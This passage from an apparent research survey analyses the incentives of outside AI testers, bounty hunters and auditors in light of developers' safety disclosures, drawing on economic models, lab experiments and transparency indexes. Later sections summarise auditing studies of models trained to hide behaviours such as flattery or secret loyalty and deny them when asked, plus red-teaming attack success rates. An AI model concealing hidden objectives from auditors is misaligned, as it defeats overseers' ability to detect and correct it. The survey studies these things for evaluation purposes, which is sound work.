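Balabanova and colleagues treat the chance of a wrong guess as fixed. But if a lazy commentator picks the likelier verdict, that chance is min(μ, 1 − μ), the same expression as the buyer's value of a perfect check. A reviewer who earns her reputation through correct verdicts, whether safe or unsafe, would then respond to safety documents much as a buyer does. She would gain most from investigating systems whose safety is most uncertain, and would have no special reason to look for failures in a system with a bad reputation.

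### Old news and untested ground

A buyer who reads about a model's weakness has learned what she needs, no matter who found it. But a tester who publishes her findings loses most of her reward if the developer discloses a failure shortly before she would have published it.

Whether a failure counts as new depends on the list it is compared with. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argued that people with no tie to a developer had too little incentive to seek out and report bias and safety problems, and no formal process for doing so. It recommended that developers try bounties. In a footnote, it suggested that model cards publicly list incentives for finding problematic behaviour that the card doesn't describe. A tester could then read the card to learn what wouldn't count. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) described bounties for new safety failures, with examples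 that included capabilities beyond those found in internal tests. If the developer keeps its internal results private, a tester can't tell in advance whether her finding will qualify.

Bounty hunters and independent researchers who publish their findings have opposite interests in what the developer discloses. Suppose half of the failures a tester might find are already in the developer's private files. A bounty hunter who earns money only for failures that are new to the developer loses half of her expected reward, and she can't avoid the known failures because she hasn't seen them. If the developer publishes the list, she can spend all her time on the rest. An independent researcher loses nothing while the list stays private, since those failures are still new to her readers. Evidence that the developer knew and kept quiet may even make a better story. Once the list is published, half of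 her possible findings are no longer new to her readers.

A tester who publishes may also see a gap in a developer's safety information as an area that perhaps nobody has tested, or at least nobody has reported on, whereas buyers in disclosure theory suspect that it hides bad results. If a card raises the belief in a model's biological safety to 0.9 and leaves persuasion at 0.4, the researcher in the example expects to gain 0.55 from testing biology and 1.8 from testing persuasion.

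She has reason to test the gap only if readers aren't too suspicious of it. If everyone, including her, treats the omission as mildly bad news and lowers the probability that the model is safe to 0.2, her gain is 1.6 and she still tests. If everyone concludes that the model is certainly unsafe, as buyers do about the worst seller in the unravelling argument, her gain drops to 1.0 and she doesn't. Nobody then demonstrates the failure, although customers or regulators might need a demonstration before they act on it.

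### Racing to be first

Unlike a buyer, a tester who publishes is worse off when others check the same product, because the first report gets most of the credit. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models this kind of competition for software bounties. Each potential searcher has a private cost of searching and decides whether to look for a bug that may not exist. If several people find it, one of them, chosen at random, gets the prize. People search if their cost is below a cut-off, which rises with the prize, the probability that the bug exists and how easy it is to find. An assurance that the developer's own tests found no bugs lowers searchers' estimate of the probability that one exists, so it reduces search, as it does for the publisher with a fixed reward.

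The same prize rule shows what happens when a developer publishes its test methods. For the researcher at μ = 0.4, a finding is worth 6. Suppose at first that testing costs everyone 1.5. A single tester expects to gain 1.8 before that cost, so one researcher tests. With two testers, each would expect only 1.35, so the second does not test. A failure that exists is therefore found half the time.

Now the developer releases its test code, which halves the cost of testing to 0.75. If only one researcher had the code, her expected profit would rise from 0.3 to 1.05. But everyone has it, so others join until there are four testers, since a fifth would lose money. Each of the four expects a profit of only about 0.09. The public benefits much more than the testers do, because four independent attempts find an existing failure 94% of the time.

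That figure assumes the four testers try different things. If they all run the developer's script unchanged, they all find the same failure or all miss it. Testing is then worthwhile for only two of them, and the chance of finding a failure stays at 50%. Together they spend 1.5, the same as the single tester spent before, and the public gets a replication but no better coverage.

When testers can't see who else is working on a problem, sometimes many of them will search at once and sometimes none will. Gersbach and colleagues also solve the case of a very large crowd in which everyone decides without knowing how many others will search. Only the people with the lowest costs take part, and their number stays limited however big the crowd is, so an existing failure can still go unfound. With the numbers above, their formulas give fewer than one searcher on average at a cost of 1.5, and a 31%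 chance that the crowd finds an existing failure. At a cost of 0.75, they give about four searchers on average and an 88% chance.

They propose planting an artificial bug that carries its own prize. Because the organiser knows that this bug exists, the prize keeps its value even when people think the rest of the system is sound. In the researcher's case, a planted failure worth 2 that she would find half the time would add 1 to her expected gain. At μ = 0.9, this would raise the gain from 0.55 to 1.55, and she would test. She might then find a real failure while looking for the planted one. One planted bug is enough to get the full benefit. The idea suits bounties better than independent research, because a planted failure isn't news.

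Competition also affects which systems people examine. In Park and Park (2026), *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, hackers choose between systems that are open to scrutiny and closed ones that cost more to examine. Openness includes documentation and promises not to sue good-faith researchers. Some hackers report what they find, while others exploit it and generally stand to gain more. Suppose examining a closed system costs 3. A researcher who would gain 2 from a finding stays away even if nobody else is looking. A criminal who would gain 10 goes ahead if his chance of being first is better than 30%. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its weakness found first by someone who will exploit it.

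The result should carry over, with some qualifications, to AI developers who withhold methods or threaten testers. The proof requires at least a few well-meaning finders who can examine the open system for free. Ordinary users who stumble on a failure would count, but systematic testing is never free. The model also assumes that every system has a weakness and that anyone who looks will find it, so it covers how openness affects *c* and *L* but not how reassurance affects μ.

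Crowding also gives developers a reason to disclose less. Open systems are easier to examine, so they draw well-meaning testers away from closed ones. A developer that documents its model thoroughly could therefore end up with more published failures than a secretive competitor whose model is worse. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) looks for a related effect in software by measuring how new bounty programmes affect existing ones.

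### Findings that others can use for free

Once a researcher has published a failure, every user of the system can act on it without paying. That is good for the users, but it gives each of them less reason to test. Lukyanov and Safaryan study this in an extension of their model. When one buyer checks, her result automatically reaches everyone else with probability ρ. Buyers decide at the same time whether to check, so nobody can wait to see what others find. If a buyer would check with probability *a* when nothing is shared, then among *n* buyers each checks with the probability *p* that solves

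**p = a × (1 − ρp)ⁿ⁻¹**

The last factor is the chance that a buyer receives no other buyer's result. Wider sharing lowers *p*, because her own check is wasted if she receives someone else's result.

Suppose two buyers each put the chance that the product is safe at 0.4. Their thresholds are very close to 1/2, and their checking costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A perfect check is worth 0.4 to each buyer.

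| | No sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given buyer checks | 80% | 44% |
| Chance that she learns the truth | 80% | 69% |
| Expected loss from mistakes | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Average spending on checks | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Total expected loss | 0.24 | 0.17 |

With full sharing, the buyers know less and make more mistakes, but they are better off because they spend much less on checking. With two buyers, full sharing reduces what they know on average, compared with no sharing, when *a* is above about 0.62.

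Outside testing of AI systems is probably far below that level, since few users of a model ever test it. In that case, sharing increases both knowledge and welfare. Suppose each of 100 buyers would check with probability 10% if results stayed private. About ten would check, and each buyer would have a 10% chance of learning the truth. With full sharing, the expected number of checks would fall to fewer than two, but each buyer's chance of learning the truth would rise to 83%.

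The developer may also change how much it publishes. Lukyanov and Safaryan find conditions under which wider sharing leads the seller to disclose more while cheaper checking leads it to disclose less, even though the seller gains from both. These conditions are narrow, since sharing must be rare and buyers must initially think the product has less than about an 18% chance of being safe. If the chance of sharing is fixed and the audience grows very large, the seller eventually publishes nothing, because buyers learn almost everything from one another. Lukyanov and Safaryan caution that this result may change if every check has a minimum cost, as serious tests of an AI model do.

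### When credit goes to one person

A buyer in the sharing model loses nothing when a neighbour does the checking, but a researcher who wants to publish loses the paper if someone else does it. Suppose two researchers are considering the same test at μ = 0.4. The test costs 1.2, and each researcher would have a 50% chance of finding a failure if one exists. One of them is already going ahead.

The second researcher's help raises the chance of finding the failure, if it exists, from 50% to 75%. If she values the discovery at 6 whoever makes it, helping is worth 0.6 × 0.25 × 6 = 0.9 to her. That is less than the cost of testing, so she leaves it to her colleague. If instead the finder gets a prize of 6, she expects 1.35 from joining and does so. Credit for being first can therefore lead a researcher to test when she would otherwise free ride. The extra test is worth its cost to society if the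 public values the discovery at more than 8, which is plausible for a serious failure and unlikely for a minor one.

Real testers care about both safety and personal rewards. According to the interviews that Park and Park draw on, hackers who report weaknesses mostly want to make systems safer, but reputation and bounties also motivate them. The more a tester cares about safety, the more readily she will move on when she hears that someone else is looking for failures.

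Levkun (2022), in *Communication with Strategic Fact-Checking*, models a fact-checker whose reward depends on the outcome. A politician, who knows whether a proposal is good, makes a claim to win over an audience. The fact-checker decides how often to check such claims, and a check sometimes fails to settle the matter. Its payoff comes from what the audience then does, and it gets no credit for exposing a falsehood as such. If the audience would accept the proposal without a check, the fact-checker is willing to pay up to

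**(1 − μ) × chance that a check works × gain from stopping a bad proposal**

This formula is the same as the fixed-reward publisher's except for the reward, so a convincing safety claim deters checking here too. When the audience would refuse a proposal without a check, checking is useful for confirming that the proposal is good. A critic who only wants the proposal to fail therefore never checks it, because the audience would already refuse. By this logic, an opponent of a company would test only the company's trusted products.

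The opponent can still be useful to the audience. Levkun finds that a fact-checker who simply wants a popular proposal to fail may check at higher costs than one who shares the audience's interests. With a check that works half the time and μ = 0.9, an opponent who values a refusal at 1 will check at a cost of up to 0.05, while a fact-checker who shares the interests of an audience with a threshold of 1/2 will check only up to 0.025. The comparison depends on how strongly each fact-checker is assumed to care about the result.

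When Levkun adds a second fact-checker, free riding returns and can leave the audience worse off than with one. Suppose a check costs 0.15 and settles a claim half the time, and each fact-checker would pay up to 0.2 for a check if it were working alone. A single fact-checker would check every claim and settle half of them. With two, in one equilibrium each skips some checks because the other may do them, and together they settle only 44% of claims. In two other equilibria, one does all the checking and the other does none. The shortfall arises only if both decide at the same time, and it would probably disappear if only the fact-checker who settled a claim got the credit.

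Evidence from political fact-checkers, who do publish under their own names, is mixed. Levkun cites a 2018 study by Lim in which the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker and PolitiFact overlapped on only one statement in ten, which looks like a division of labour. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found a lot of duplication. Only 22% of the narratives in its data were checked by just one organisation, and the most prominent and the easiest to debunk seem to have attracted several organisations at once. The two studies count different things, since one narrative can contain many statements. The publisher's formula predicts the second pattern, because prominence raises *b* and ease lowers *c*. For AI, this suggests that several groups may jailbreak the same famous chatbot while an obscure but dangerous feature goes untested.

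A race also favours speed. Levkun, citing Lucas Graves's 2016 book on fact-checking, notes that editors at FactCheck.org felt more deadline pressure once national rivals appeared. In 2009 the organisation started a series of shorter checks that it could publish sooner.

### Who pays, and what readers make of silence

Users could pay for the testing themselves. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who choose between a free outlet that makes random recommendations and one that investigates developers and charges for its reports. The paid outlet pushes developers towards safety only if its reports are accurate enough and neither the reports nor safe development costs too much.

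The outlets in that model don't choose whether to investigate, so the model can't show how a safety document would change their incentives. It does show how an outlet that investigates can lose its customers. Under the model's payoffs, once nearly every developer is safe, a user does better to adopt AI products without paying for advice. The incentives of an outlet funded by subscriptions therefore depend indirectly on those of its buyers. Researchers who publish for free avoid this problem, but they need a salary or a grant from someone else.

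None of these models both rewards a tester for finding new failures and lets the tester choose what to publish. In Lukyanov and Safaryan, results spread automatically, and they note that letting a buyer conceal a finding would create a further signalling problem. That problem applies to AI because, if researchers publish failures but not clean results, readers can't tell an AI model that passed many outside tests from one that nobody tested.

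At μ = 0.4, readers who know that a researcher ran her test and found nothing should raise their belief to 0.57. If she publishes only failures and readers think there was an even chance that she ran the test, her silence should raise their belief only to 0.47, which isn't enough for a buyer with a threshold of 1/2. Reporting the clean result would have changed that buyer's decision, but nobody paid the researcher to report it.

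Readers may also doubt whether a published claim rests on any testing. In Odora (2025), *The Model of Clickbait*, a media outlet can pay to gather information before it publishes an article, and readers don't know whether the outlet is opportunistic. If readers can't tell a careful report of a failure from a careless one, careful researchers earn less for the same work, and the loss is largest where careful testing costs most.

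## Laboratory experiments on free information and costly checking

The formulas so far assume that people work out what another test is worth before running it. Economists have tested how well this assumption holds by having volunteers make small decisions with information that costs money. The volunteers earned money for being right and reported to nobody, so they resemble buyers more than researchers. Their choices still show how much people cut back on checking after learning something for free.

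### Guessing the colour of a jar

Aycinena, Elbittar, Gomberg and Rentschler ran the most relevant of these experiments, described in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* In each of 24 rounds, participants guessed whether a jar was red or blue, with both equally likely. The jar held 100 balls, 60 of its own colour and 40 of the other. Participants saw four random balls for free and could buy up to five more, at a price per ball that varied between 0 and 100 units from round to round. A correct guess earned 1,000 units and a wrong one 300, minus any spending on balls.

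Some participants saw all four free balls before deciding how many to buy, some saw two before and two after, and some saw all four after. The first wave had 72 participants, mostly students at a university in Guatemala, and the second had 84 students at Chapman University in the United States. Students in the second wave later played under the other two timings, so Aycinena and colleagues could compare the same person's purchases under different timings.

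Every participant eventually got four free balls, so the experiment can show the effect of getting free information earlier or later, but not what people would have bought without free information.

### When one more ball is worthless

Suppose a participant has seen three red balls and one blue, and will get no more free balls. She should put the probability of a red jar at 9/13, or about 69%. If she bought one ball and it was blue, red would still lead three to two, and a second blue ball would only produce a tie. She therefore has to buy at least three balls before they can overturn her guess. Based on the values in the working paper, this is worthwhile only if each ball costs less than about 6 units.

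Now suppose she has seen two red balls and knows that two more free ones will follow. Her belief is again 9/13, but a single bought ball can now matter. With probability 22%, both of the later free balls are blue and the count is tied. The bought ball then breaks the tie and raises her chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 60%. A correct guess pays 700 units more than a wrong one, so the ball is worth

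**0.22 × 0.1 × 700 ≈ 15 units**

and she should buy it at any price below that.

The promise of free balls has the opposite effect on someone who doesn't lean either way. If she has seen two balls of each colour and no more free ones are coming, one bought ball decides her guess and is worth 70 units. If she has seen nothing yet and four free balls are still to come, those will probably decide her guess anyway, and a bought ball is worth only about 24 units.

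### What participants bought

The table shows purchases in the main task, with both waves combined.

| Belief in the likelier colour | Free balls seen | Free balls to come | Predicted to buy | Actually bought | Average number of balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | None | 4 | 25.1% | 54.7% | 1.35 |
| 1/2 | One of each | 2 | 34.9% | 66.1% | 1.55 |
| 1/2 | Two of each | 0 | 68.1% | 74.7% | 1.73 |
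| 9/13 | Two alike | 2 | 15.1% | 53.5% | 1.17 |
| 9/13 | Three to one | 0 | 4.3% | 34.5% | 0.85 |
| 81/97 | Four alike | 0 | 2.8% | 21.3% | 0.56 |

At a belief of 9/13, the promise of two more free balls raised the share of participants who bought any balls from 34.5% to 53.5%, and the average number bought by 37%. When the same people made choices both with and without the promise, it raised the share from about 31% to 41% and the number of balls by 16%. After adjusting for price and other factors, Aycinena and colleagues estimate that the promise made a purchase 8 to 17 percentage points more likely. The evidence that it increased the number of balls bought is weaker and only borders on statistical significance. Only 17 of the 84 students in the second wave moved in the direction opposite to the model's prediction for them.

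Undecided participants did the reverse, as the theory predicts. Of these, 74.7% bought at least one ball when no free balls were coming, but only 54.7% did when they were due to receive four.

The rows with no free balls to come also show deterrence. The share of participants who bought fell from 74.7% at a belief of 50% to 34.5% at 69% and 21.3% at 84%. Averaged over all possible results of the free balls, 45.9% of participants bought when all four came first and 54.7% when all four came later, although the model predicts almost no difference.

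Participants also bought far more often than the model predicts. With three balls to one and nothing more to come, the model predicts that about 4% would buy, but eight times as many did. Risk aversion doesn't explain this. Aycinena and colleagues mention curiosity and fear of regret, which other researchers have suggested as explanations for similar results, but their own experiment can't separate the possible causes. If AI testers are at least as curious as the student participants, a reassuring system card will deter fewer of them than the model implies.

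The extra purchases helped participants little. At a belief of 9/13, those with free balls still to come guessed correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 71.2% for those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### A card now or a report later

A system card published before anyone has tested the model is like free balls that arrive first in an experiment. It leaves many readers leaning one way, and a small test may then be too weak to change their minds. Suppose a hospital has read a card and leans towards buying the model. Even a bad result in a one-week trial might not stop the purchase. But if an outside audit is due next month, bad results from both might stop it, so the trial is worth running now. An undecided hospital has more reason to skip the trial and wait for the audit.

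This works only if the later report could contain bad news. Participants in the experiment knew that they would see the remaining balls and that nobody could select only the favorable ones. A developer's promise to publish more results later gives readers less reason to prepare for bad news, because the developer can leave out unfavorable results.

The comparison with researchers who publish is weaker still, because a participant had no audience and a red ball was as useful to her as a blue one. Suppose she had instead earned a fee for every ball that contradicted the likelier colour, much as a researcher gets a publication for finding a failure. Even a single ball would then have been worth buying at a low enough price. The next ball would have contradicted the likelier colour 46% of the time at a belief of 9/13 and 43% at 81/97, so her demand would have barely fallen as she grew more certain.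 She would also have risked losing a discovery to the promised report.

### How people read silence

Readers of a card also have to decide how to interpret a missing section. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number and earned more the more accurate the guess was. The sender earned more when the guess was higher.

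Senders withheld 89% of 1s, more than half of 2s, less than a fifth of 3s, and less than a tenth of 4s and 5s. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should disclose it.

Receivers knew that silence was a bad sign but didn't lower their guesses enough. In one group that got no feedback, the withheld numbers averaged 1.73 and receivers guessed 2.24 on average. Had they ignored the silence, they would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, so they made about 60% of the needed correction. Receivers also guessed about 2.2 when a sender reported a 2, so she lost nothing by withholding it.

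Feedback helped when it was immediate and specific. In another group, participants learned the secret number after every round. Over the last 15 rounds, these receivers guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46, and senders reported more of their 2s. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some participants general statistics on how often senders had reported and withheld each number, but their guesses didn't improve over five more rounds. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't reduce receivers' percentage losses either. Receivers who had been senders in earlier rounds still guessed too high if they got no feedback.

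Readers of system cards are closer to the groups without feedback, since they seldom find out what a missing section would have contained. An index of the topics each developer omits resembles the statistics that didn't help participants. Published failures in areas a card left out are closer to the feedback that improved their judgments, but readers would have to see them often to learn much.

Receivers in this experiment could guess at undisclosed information but not investigate it, so the results show what people believe when nothing is disclosed, not how much they would pay to find out. If readers of system cards are as trusting as these receivers, some buyers will accept models they should have checked. A researcher who is more sceptical than her readers would then have more reason to test the area the card omits.

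### Choosing among AI systems of unknown quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with simulated AI products in *When Life Gives You AI*. The 330 participants, recruited online, made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

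Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which worked as partial disclosure. A low score always meant a bad system, but a third of the bad systems had high scores. A further group of 30 people, for whom nine of the ten systems were bad, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

| Bad systems out of ten | Information shown | Change in odds of picking a bad system | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
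|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy score | −91% | 1.2 |
| 6 | Accuracy score | −60% | 0.8 |
| 9 | Accuracy score | −55% | 0.3 (not significant) |
| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | −99.7% | 3.0 |

The table compares each group with participants who saw only names. The odds and the extra correct answers are converted from Erlei and colleagues' regression results, counting 30 coins as one correct answer.

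The accuracy score changed which AI systems people used but had no significant effect on how often they used AI. People did almost as well with six bad systems and a score as with three bad systems and no score. The score helped less as bad systems became more common, because more of the high scores then belonged to bad systems. Full disclosure made people use AI more, but they still handed over only 58% of their decisions and lost about a fifth of what they could have earned.

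Partial information can therefore change what people choose without changing how much they do, as would happen if testers were diverted. But participants could read the scores for free and couldn't investigate further. A developer could also use the gap between the two kinds of disclosure by publishing a strong benchmark score and omitting the weakness it doesn't capture.

### What auditors find when they know more

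In a separate group of experiments, researchers give auditors a model with a hidden flaw and vary the auditors' tools or information. The auditors have already agreed to look, or are AI agents running on a fixed budget, so these experiments measure success at finding the flaw but not willingness to test.

In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams with different kinds of access looked for a model's hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access made the difference.

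Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a country, and not to disclose it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue.

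One of their comparisons comes close to a test of documentation. The agent received summaries of 50 conversations from an earlier automated audit of the same model. Its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but what it found changed a great deal. In 41 of 64 runs, it identified models that deferred too much to users, up from 17 without the summaries. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, its successes fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. The earlier audit had concentrated on a narrow set of scenarios, many of them about sabotage. A human tester who starts from a developer's published tests could similarly find more of the problems that the developer's methods bring out and fewer of the others.

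Other information helps only if it is specific. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors without access to a model's internals began to detect its hidden loyalty only after learning whom it favoured, and detection then rose only modestly.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how often an AI attacker succeeded under different instructions. They rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises to cover three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a harm very broadly or very precisely than at the middle level of detail. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions explicitly defined the harm.

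The results on detail are firmer because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the level of detail. Examples and definitions were part of the five original sets of instructions, so their separate effects are harder to isolate. Still, a card that shows an actual failure may help testers more than one that carefully defines the category of failure.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly given human testers different amounts of safety documentation and rewarded them for publishable findings. Such an experiment would be feasible because Sheshadri and colleagues have released models with known flaws, so experimenters could count the flaws that testers miss.

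Experimenters would randomly give each tester a full card, a partial card or no card. The full card might report tests for flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalties, along with one known failure. The partial card would omit the section on loyalties. Testers would also need an alternative to testing, such as a routine task at a fixed hourly wage. Otherwise they might test for the whole session, and the experimenters couldn't tell whether the card had discouraged them.

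The most important part of the design is how testers are rewarded. Half of the testers in each group would compete to be the first to report a failure that the card didn't mention. A panel of readers who had seen the same card would rate how surprising and important each finding was, and testers would earn more for higher ratings. The other half would act as buyers and be paid for correctly judging whether the model was safe to use. If the publisher's formula is right, a reassuring card should affect the two halves differently, especially when the panel believes the card and the testers don't.

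Experimenters would record how long each person tested, which areas they tried and in what order, and how many real failures, duplicates and false alarms they reported. Comparing total hours with those of the group without a card would show whether the card deterred or encouraged testing, and comparing hours by area would show whether it shifted testing from some areas to others.

The effect of the partial card depends on why the section is missing. If a coin toss removed it and testers know this, they can infer nothing from the gap. If another participant chose what to leave out and earned more when readers trusted the model, testers would have a reason to be suspicious. Running both versions would separate the effect of missing information from the effect of suspicion. Another group could receive the partial card and a promise of the rest after the testing period, to see whether the jar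 result holds for people who might lose a discovery to the later report.

Such an experiment would be expensive. It would need about 100 testers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 34.5% and 53.5% in the jar experiment. With three kinds of card and two kinds of reward, there would be six groups, or about 600 people, and skilled red teamers cost more than students. Fewer testers would be needed if each examined several models with different cards, but a tester who found a serious failure in a model with a reassuring card would probably trust the next card less.

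## What AI developers disclose and what outsiders test: the records

An experiment on that scale may never get funding, but several research groups have recorded what developers publish and what outsiders test, in data covering hundreds of documents and thousands of models. The data clearly show how incomplete developers' disclosure is, but they are weaker evidence on why outsiders test what they do.

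### How much developers disclose

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has graded AI companies on what they make public. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model for each. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the index team compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

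The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. These indicators matter most to an outside tester:

| What the company publishes | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| The outside parties it contracts to evaluate risk | 5 |
| That it gives outside researchers free credits to use its model | 5 |
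| Results of pre-release risk tests, at launch | 4 |
| Evidence on how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |

A list of risks shows outsiders what the developer considered, but it doesn't make any test easier to run. Code and prompts would, but almost no company publishes them. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose more about capabilities than about risks because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could invite lawsuits.

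The scores range from 14 to 95, which is hard to reconcile with the unravelling argument that nearly every seller will disclose because buyers are suspicious of silence. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, not market pressure. They did find some sign of pressure from buyers, since the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers can use details about data and risks when they choose a model, so a seller gains more by providing them. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

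The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports the fall but notes that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed, and fewer of them wrote their own reports, which tend to score higher.

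Cases where a developer cut back a specific disclosure are better evidence of a decline. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how it used reviewers and automated systems to catch misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. The card for o3, the model in the 2025 index, has much less information about this. A researcher who tests through an ordinary account therefore has less information for estimating *L*, the expected penalty for testing.

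The index predates the longer system cards of 2026, but narrower reviews from that year find similar gaps. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checked the public documents of 14 popular image and video generators for information on child sexual abuse material. Several generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no card, and only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on the subject. The other companies may have safeguards they haven't described.

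*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that cards for open-weight models also often leave out whether a model's safety behaviour comes from an earlier system it was built on. A tester who finds a failure then doesn't know how many related models share it, even though a failure shared by a whole family of models would be a bigger finding.

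### Developers' evaluations and outsiders' evaluations

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published when they released a model with 248 later sources, such as papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the other 20, a developer reported on its own models as well as other companies'. The study covers seven topics, from bias to the working conditions of content moderators, but not dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons.

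Each source received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic. A vague mention scored 1, a concrete result scored 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret it scored 3. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

That gap partly reflects how the study gathered its sources. A developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out. The study found outside papers and leaderboards by searching for evaluations on each topic, so they nearly always contained something relevant. The comparison shows that outsiders who study bias describe their work in more detail than developers do, but not that outsiders have examined every model that developers neglect.

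The topics differ more usefully. The scores in this table are averages for the 186 release reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures.

| Topic | Developers' detail (0–3) | Outside evaluation | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | Thorough | The model and test prompts |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | Thorough | The model and test prompts |
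| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | Thorough | The model and test prompts |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | Limited | Energy use and data centre locations |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | Limited | The developer's computing use and spending |
| Privacy | 0.28 | Limited | Reliable methods, which are scarce |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 | Almost none | Records of who did the work and on what terms |

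Developers' average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 1.07 for models released up to September 2023 to 0.23 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. The average for bias fell from 0.96 to 0.57, but for sensitive content it fell only from 0.94 to 0.81. Changes in the mix of developers could explain some of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release.

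They interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they help a product sell, affect business metrics or are required by regulators. Another said that companies stay silent about the environment because they don't want to look bad. If that is right, readers should treat this silence as bad news, much as buyers do in disclosure theory.

The study and the transparency index rank developers very differently. In the study, Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18 for social impacts, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic. On the index's five risk indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60%, and Google and Meta each scored 20%. The study's averages include older models, and the two projects measure different things. A researcher studying whether "more transparent" developers attract more testing would get different answers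 from the two rankings.

### Silence, claims and cheap tests

Outsiders might mostly test topics that developers don't address, as diversion predicts. They might instead test where developers make claims, as the publisher's formula predicts when a surprising failure earns more. Or they might test wherever testing is easiest, whatever the developer has published, as the bookkeeping formula predicts if *c* varies more than the other terms.

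The social-impact data best fit the explanation that outsiders study what takes few resources to study. They do thorough work on the three topics that need little more than a model and some prompts. Developers report little on moderation labour, and outsiders rarely study it because they can't get the records. Developers' environmental reporting has fallen sharply, and outsiders can't fill that gap without data on energy use. When developers don't report on a topic, outsiders seem to respond by testing it only if they can do so without the developers' help.

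The three topics that outsiders test thoroughly are also the three on which developers report most. It is harder here to tell whether outsiders choose topics because of developers' claims or because the topics are easier to test. An interviewee suggested that the topics overlap because sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most of the others. That would make it attractive to both groups, even if neither read the other's work.

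Bias offers the best evidence for diversion, because outsiders cover it well and developers now report less on it. But outsiders would have studied bias anyway if it was interesting and took few resources to study. Their work shows diversion only if it grew because developers reported less.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compiled a larger database of about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. For each pair of a model and a benchmark it had taken, they looked at who had reported the result. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agentic benchmarks, which require a model to carry out a task over many steps, and for 0.8% of pairs on safety benchmarks.

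This also fits the cost explanation, since agentic tests usually take more time and computing than a list of questions. It fits the claims explanation less well, because developers advertise their agentic results, yet outsiders leave a larger share of these unchecked than of any other kind. However, the unchecked share also depends on how much developers publish. If they publish few safety scores, few can come from developers alone. The database also draws on evaluation software, leaderboards and volunteers, so it probably misses many safety results that appear only in a system card.

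Only 1.8% of all pairs had results from more than one party, and only 180 pairs had results from both the developer and an outsider. Outside researchers may test the same broad topics as developers, but they rarely seem to repeat the developer's own test. This is consistent with replication bringing researchers little reward unless it overturns a well-known claim.

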